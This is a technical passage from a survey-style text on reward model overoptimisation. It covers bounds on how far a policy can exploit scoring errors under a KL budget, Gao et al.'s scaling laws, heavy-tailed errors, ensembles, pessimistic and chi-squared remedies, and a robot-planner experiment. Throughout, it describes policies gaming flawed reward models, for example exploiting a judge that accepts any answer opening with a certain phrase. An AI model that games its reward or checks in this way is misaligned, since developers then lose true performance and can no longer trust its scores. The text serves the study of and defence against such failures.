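With a budget of K = 5 nats, errors can inflate the average score by at most σ√(2K) ≈ 3.16σ. If the errors are normal, a policy that uses its whole budget to exploit them reaches this limit. Selecting one of m equally likely candidates uses ln m nats, and substituting this for K gives σ√(2 ln m), the bound for the highest of m noisy scores.

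Now suppose a developer scores each thought by the average of n right-or-wrong rewards, saves the scores and trains against them. A reward of 0 or 1 has a range of 1, so the average is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1/(2√n), and the overstatement is at most √(K/(2n)). It stays below η if

n ≥ K/(2η²)

For K = 5 and η = 0.05, the minimum is 1,000 rollouts per thought. Halving η raises it to 4,000, while halving K lowers it to 500. If each score also subtracts the success rate of its own n direct answers, the minimum doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 in each mode. Scores redrawn at every use have no such minimum, because each use draws a new error.

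The guarantee holds on average over the random draw of the saved scores, so an unlucky set of scores can exceed the bound. The guarantee also assumes independent rollouts and a correct verifier.

For a verifier's systematic mistakes, σ can be much larger than the standard deviation. The judge described earlier accepts any answer that opens with a certain phrase. If 1% of responses have the phrase and half of those are wrong, the standard deviation of the judge's error is 0.07, which would give a limit of 0.10 at one nat. But one nat can raise the phrase's share from 1% to 36%, and the overstatement is then 0.17. The correct σ for an error this rare and large is 0.31, which gives a valid limit of 0.43.

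### The divergence of best-of-N selection

Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the starting policy and returns the one with the highest score. It changes no parameters, but its output still diverges from π₀. Let u be the share of π₀'s responses that score lower than a given one. For a single random response, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N it has density N u^(N−1), and the average of ln u is then −1/N. The divergence is therefore

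KL = E[ln N + (N − 1) ln u] = ln N − (N − 1)/N

K is 1.8 nats for N = 16 and 5.0 nats for N = 400. With 16 candidates and normal errors, the bound on the overstatement, σ√(2K), is 1.92σ, close to the exact value of 1.77σ for equally good candidates.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is an upper bound on the divergence. If a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, the divergence never exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.69, however large N is. The formula is nearly exact when each possible response is very unlikely, as with long texts, and no two responses have the same score.

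*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends this result and applies the σ√(2K) bound to the score itself. If scores are sub-Gaussian under the starting policy, their average can rise at most in proportion to √K, whichever algorithm is used.

### The rise and fall of true reward

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Human judgements were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. Gao and colleagues called its score the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, fitted proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to the labels, and optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies. With d = √K and the gold reward R measured from its starting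 value, the results fitted

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. In both cases the gold reward rises at first and later falls, although the proxy's score keeps rising. Under the first formula the peak comes at d = α/(2β) and the whole gain has gone at d = α/β, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. Under the second, the gain disappears at about seven times the divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

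Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance, and four passes over the same data were no better than one. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model.

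Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length where it no longer helps. Independent normal noise cannot explain the fall, because a fixed fraction h² of the measured gain would then be real, as with the winner's lead, and the gold reward would keep rising, only more slowly than the score.

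### How the number of comparisons limits the gain

The 2022 study found no simple law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ (σ now describes true rewards, not errors). A prompt makes each response a candidate answer with probability p, and the data consist of M comparisons between pairs chosen without knowledge of the rewards. The gain in true reward over a starting policy that knows nothing about them is then at most

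σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The K part follows from the argument above, with the true reward in place of the error. Under the starting policy, the choice of response is independent of the rewards, so the reward of the chosen response is normally distributed and the same inequality gives the bound σ√(2K).

The M part starts from the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one gives only the average reward. The gain therefore cannot exceed the expected value of Z, the largest advantage over the average among the compared responses that are candidates for the prompt, or zero if none is positive. There are at most 2pM such candidates on average. Since the exponential of a maximum is no larger than the sum of the exponentials,

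E[exp(tZ)] ≤ 1 + 2pM exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) exp(t²σ²/2)

Taking logarithms and using Jensen's inequality gives E[Z] ≤ ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2. Minimising the right-hand side over t gives E[Z] ≤ σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

If p is one in a thousand, 30,000 comparisons limit the gain to 2.87σ and 300,000 limit it to 3.58σ. With 300,000 comparisons, this limit is lower than the one set by the budget K once K exceeds 6.4 nats, so a bigger budget cannot help. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a gain of this order is possible. Their construction compares every pair within a group of about √(2M) responses, which reveals the group's full ranking. For large M and K, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of at most about √2.

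The experiment used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold reward. Qwen3-4B-Instruct generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model compared them in 300 pairs per prompt. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They then applied best-of-N selection to 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward reached at any N.

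For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The data clearly show diminishing returns, but it is harder to establish that the peaks follow √(ln M) rather than ln M, because the two are almost linearly related over this range. Statistical tests favoured √(ln M) for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the gold ranking, ln M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better.

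The proof does not directly cover these proxies, because in its model a comparison gives information only about the responses compared. The proxies are neural networks, which generalise to new responses, and every response in the test was new. The parameter p represents this generalisation, but nobody can calculate its value from a dataset. The experiment also added prompts when it added comparisons, so either could have produced the improvement.

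Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow like ln(pM). Because p is unknown, a developer can use this rule to adjust a working budget as the data grow, but not to choose the first budget. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that the point at which further optimisation becomes harmful cannot be located in advance. A developer can still look for that point during training by checking the true reward on a sample of responses.

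### Why a rising limit is compatible with a falling reward

The bound of Aouad and colleagues never falls as K grows, because it concerns the best policy available within the budget, and that policy can leave part of the budget unused. The gold reward in the 2022 experiments does fall, because a policy that follows the proxy uses the whole budget.

In the following invented example, 50% of responses are wrong and score 0, 49.9% are right and score 1, and 0.1% are wrong but score 2. The third column is for the policy with the highest average score at each divergence.

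| KL divergence (nats) | Average score | True reward | Best possible true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 2.8 | 1.45 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 5.6 | 1.86 | 0.14 | 1 |

At first the policy mostly moves from wrong answers to right ones, because responses that the estimate overrates are too rare to matter. Once nearly all its answers are right, the policy can raise its estimated reward further only by replacing them with overrated ones.

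The possibility proof avoids this problem by using an ideal proxy, which scores each response by its expected true reward given all the comparisons. The average proxy score then equals the average true reward for any policy, so optimising the proxy cannot do harm on average. A fitted network has no such guarantee. The experiment does not test the decline, because it records each proxy's gain at its peak.

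### When a KL penalty does not help

The σ√(2K) bound fails for heavy-tailed errors, whose probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small divergence from the starting policy.

Their construction raises the total probability of responses with errors above t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average error, and the divergence is at most about

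(c/t) × ln(1/P₀(e > t))

where P₀ is the probability under the starting policy. With heavy tails the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence tends to zero as t increases. Suppose that the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. Raising the chance of an error above 100 from one in a million to one in a hundred adds at least about 1 to the average score and costs 0.08 nats. Using errors above 10,000 in the same way costs 0.002 nats. If the errors were normal with standard deviation 1, adding 1 would cost at least half a nat. The average true reward barely changes at such small divergences if its own tails are light.

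This problem can occur with unbounded rewards but not with success rates, which are bounded. Clipping unbounded rewards is not always a solution. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, where clipping would remove the incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

Tests of two open reward models suggest that their errors have light tails. When Starling 7B scored 16,000 texts by Llama 7B-chat, the scores were approximately normal. The tests also included a search for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of responses would require a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. However, the search could not cover every sequence.

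Even when errors have light tails, stricter selection can lower the average true reward if the size of the errors depends on the true reward. In another example from Kwa and colleagues, true rewards are normal with standard deviation 1. The error has standard deviation 2 for responses whose true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. It averages zero at every level of true reward. The average true reward is 0.74 among responses that score above 1 but only 0.34 among those that score above 3, because nearly all responses scoring above 3 have a true reward between −1 and 1 and a large error. The paper gives zero as the limit under ever stricter selection, but the average in fact turns back up towards 1. If the errors were normal and independent of the true reward, the average would rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues think that dependence between errors and true rewards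 explains the decline found in 2022.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

A reward model can also rank every pair correctly and still be a poor choice for training. If it scores a right answer 0.51 and a wrong one 0.50, the policy gradient is a hundred times smaller than with scores of 1 and 0. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed for a given gain in true reward grows at least as fast as V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the scores over the starting policy's responses. Low variance is a bigger problem with a KL penalty. If the scores are normally distributed and the penalty is λ per nat, the best policy is V/(2λ²) nats from the starting policy, which is very little when V is low.

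Razin and colleagues compared proxy rewards on Pythia-2.8B, using an existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five proxies on its rankings and made a sixth by compressing the true reward without changing how it ranked responses. After they put all the models on a common scale, the compressed proxy had perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.11. Another proxy ranked only 66% of the policy's own responses correctly but had a variance of 0.63. Training with the compressed proxy raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate proxies.

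For the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy raised the true reward more than training on the true reward, which had a variance of 0.26. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell. Across all the models, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on standard comparisons. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These runs used RLOO, whereas GRPO would enlarge small differences within a group because it divides by the standard deviation.

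### Ensembles and pessimistic selection

Averaging several reward models reduces the errors they don't share. If m models have errors with standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ between any two, the error of their average has standard deviation σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m). At ρ = 0.5, averaging five models reduces the standard deviation by 23%, and averaging infinitely many would reduce it by 29%. Under the σ√(2K) bound on overstatement, where K is the KL budget, averaging at this correlation would let a developer at most double K without raising the bound.

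Ensembles have had only limited benefits in experiments. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used preferences from human annotators and found that ensembles reduced exploitation of reward models but did not prevent several real cases of it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models judged a policy's solutions to GSM8K problems. Their combined reward was smoother than a single judge's, but late in training the policy's accuracy still fell while the reward kept rising.

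Pessimistic selection subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each score. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical responses. A large prediction error indicates an unusual response, which loses points accordingly. They tested the method on best-of-N selection from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

| Test | Selection by | Highest accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
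|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| GSM8K | Reward model minus penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| GSM8K | Penalty only | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | Reward model | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| MATH-500 | Reward model minus penalty | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| MATH-500 | Penalty only | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | Reward model | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| BigBench-Hard | Reward model minus penalty | 18.5% | 11.0% |
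| BigBench-Hard | Penalty only | 22.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K, the source of its training prompts. However, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical response did nearly as well on GSM8K and better on the other two tests. This reward model apparently helped little in selecting among hundreds of responses, so the results show that avoiding unusual responses helps, but are weaker evidence that pessimism can recover the useful information in a reward model's scores. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, increasing the penalty's weight from 0.2 to 0.8 raised accuracy at N = 512 from 72.5% to 81.0%.

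### Chi-squared regularisation

When only the standard deviation of the errors, σ_e, is known, the worst case is much worse than for normal errors, because all the error may be concentrated in a few responses that selection is likely to find. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that the loss from best-of-N can grow as √N times the reward model's typical error, rather than √(ln N) times. Its example puts the error on a fraction 3/N of responses, and N draws include at least one of these responses more than 95% of the time.

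The chi-squared divergence measures the distance that matters in this case. Let w(y) = π(y)/π₀(y) be the factor by which the policy has changed the probability of a response, and define χ² = E₀[(w − 1)²]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_π[e] = E₀[(w − 1)e] ≤ σ_e√χ²

This holds for any error with a finite standard deviation, even a heavy-tailed one. When the policy raised the chance of an error above 100 from one in a million to one in a hundred, the KL divergence was 0.08 but the χ² divergence was about 100. A χ² penalty would strongly discourage that policy.

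The limit based on chi-squared divergence is more conservative than the sub-Gaussian one. Mroueh gives the chi-squared divergence of best-of-N as at most (N − 1)²/(2N − 1), so at N = 400 the guaranteed limit is 14.1σ_e, compared with 3.16σ under the sub-Gaussian assumption.

As a training penalty, chi-squared has a convenient property. For any λ > 0,

σ_e√χ² ≤ λχ²/2 + σ_e²/(2λ)

With a penalty of λχ²/2, a policy's penalised score can therefore exceed its true reward by at most σ_e²/(2λ), however far the policy moves. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses this cancellation to prove guarantees for learning from preferences. A small λ still lets the policy exploit errors in the estimate, while a large one also keeps it away from responses that really are better.

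### A test with robot planners

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) compared several of these remedies on simulated robots rather than language models. The robots first learned a policy by imitation. At each step, a planner made 256 noisy variations of the policy's next actions, scored them with a reward model fitted to preferences, and executed an average weighted towards the highest-scoring variations. A temperature setting controlled the strength of this weighting.

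This search raised the return of HalfCheetah, a running robot, from 412 to 980 when the true reward was the scorer. When the scorer was fitted to crowd-sourced preferences, searching harder lowered the return from 480 to 262. The clearest failure was on a robot arm that had to open a drawer. Its scorer was fitted to 300 pairs of clips, which one of the experimenters compared without knowing their true returns, and it agreed with 97% of held-out comparisons. The imitation policy opened the drawer every time, but hard search with this scorer never opened it in 20 runs.

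Hard search failed partly because the labeller could not tell 55 of the 300 pairs apart. With only the 245 decided pairs, hard search never opened the drawer, but when Bakshi and Bose ranked all 300 pairs by true return, it opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. A planner choosing among similar plans needs these close comparisons. Another drawer scorer had 88% held-out accuracy, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns of the planner's proposals. Bakshi and Bose prove that the average true return of plans selected this way rises with harder search for exactly as long as scores and true returns are positively correlated among the currently favoured plans.

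Their version of the chi-squared bound gives a stopping rule. If the errors vary more across the proposals than the scores do, no amount of search can guarantee a gain. Otherwise, chi-squared weights give the best guarantee, at a temperature that depends on the spread of the errors. They estimated this spread by having 100 pairs of proposals ranked by true return. The table gives returns under hard search, except in the first and last rows.

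| Method | HalfCheetah | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate-slide, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy, no planner | 412 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Single scorer | 262 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Five scorers, mean minus standard deviation | 295 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Chi-squared weights | 364 | 480 | 211 | 448 |
| Calibrated stopping rule | 357 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

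The pessimistic ensemble worked well on the drawer with synthetic labels, where the scorers disagreed about unfamiliar states, but not with human labels. Scorers trained on the same labels make similar mistakes, so their disagreement understated the true spread of errors by a factor of up to 2.8. Chi-squared weights alone did little at a fixed temperature. The calibrated rule was the safest, but on the drawer with human labels it succeeded by not searching at all, and it did not beat the imitation policy in any of these columns. Its performance also depends on who ranks the calibration pairs. When the person who had labelled the training pairs ranked these as well, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs, because the scorer and the person judging it missed the same errors.

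Search did help on a window-opening task, where it raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392, depending on the number of labels. The experiments used small networks in simulation, with most results averaged over ten runs, but the pattern resembles that in language models. Within each task, the change in return roughly followed ad − bd², which has the same form as the best-of-N formula of Gao and colleagues.

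Extra labels helped most when they covered trajectories the planner produced. Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 labels on trajectories from a planner that was already exploiting its first scorer. Hard search then scored 834 on the drawer instead of 504, and the pessimistic ensemble scored 975, about as much as with 2,000 labels collected in advance. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning predicts a similar benefit. If a developer covers the same distance d in k equal stages and fits a new reward model before each stage, the gold reward rises by an extra βd ln k, provided that α and β stay the same across stages.
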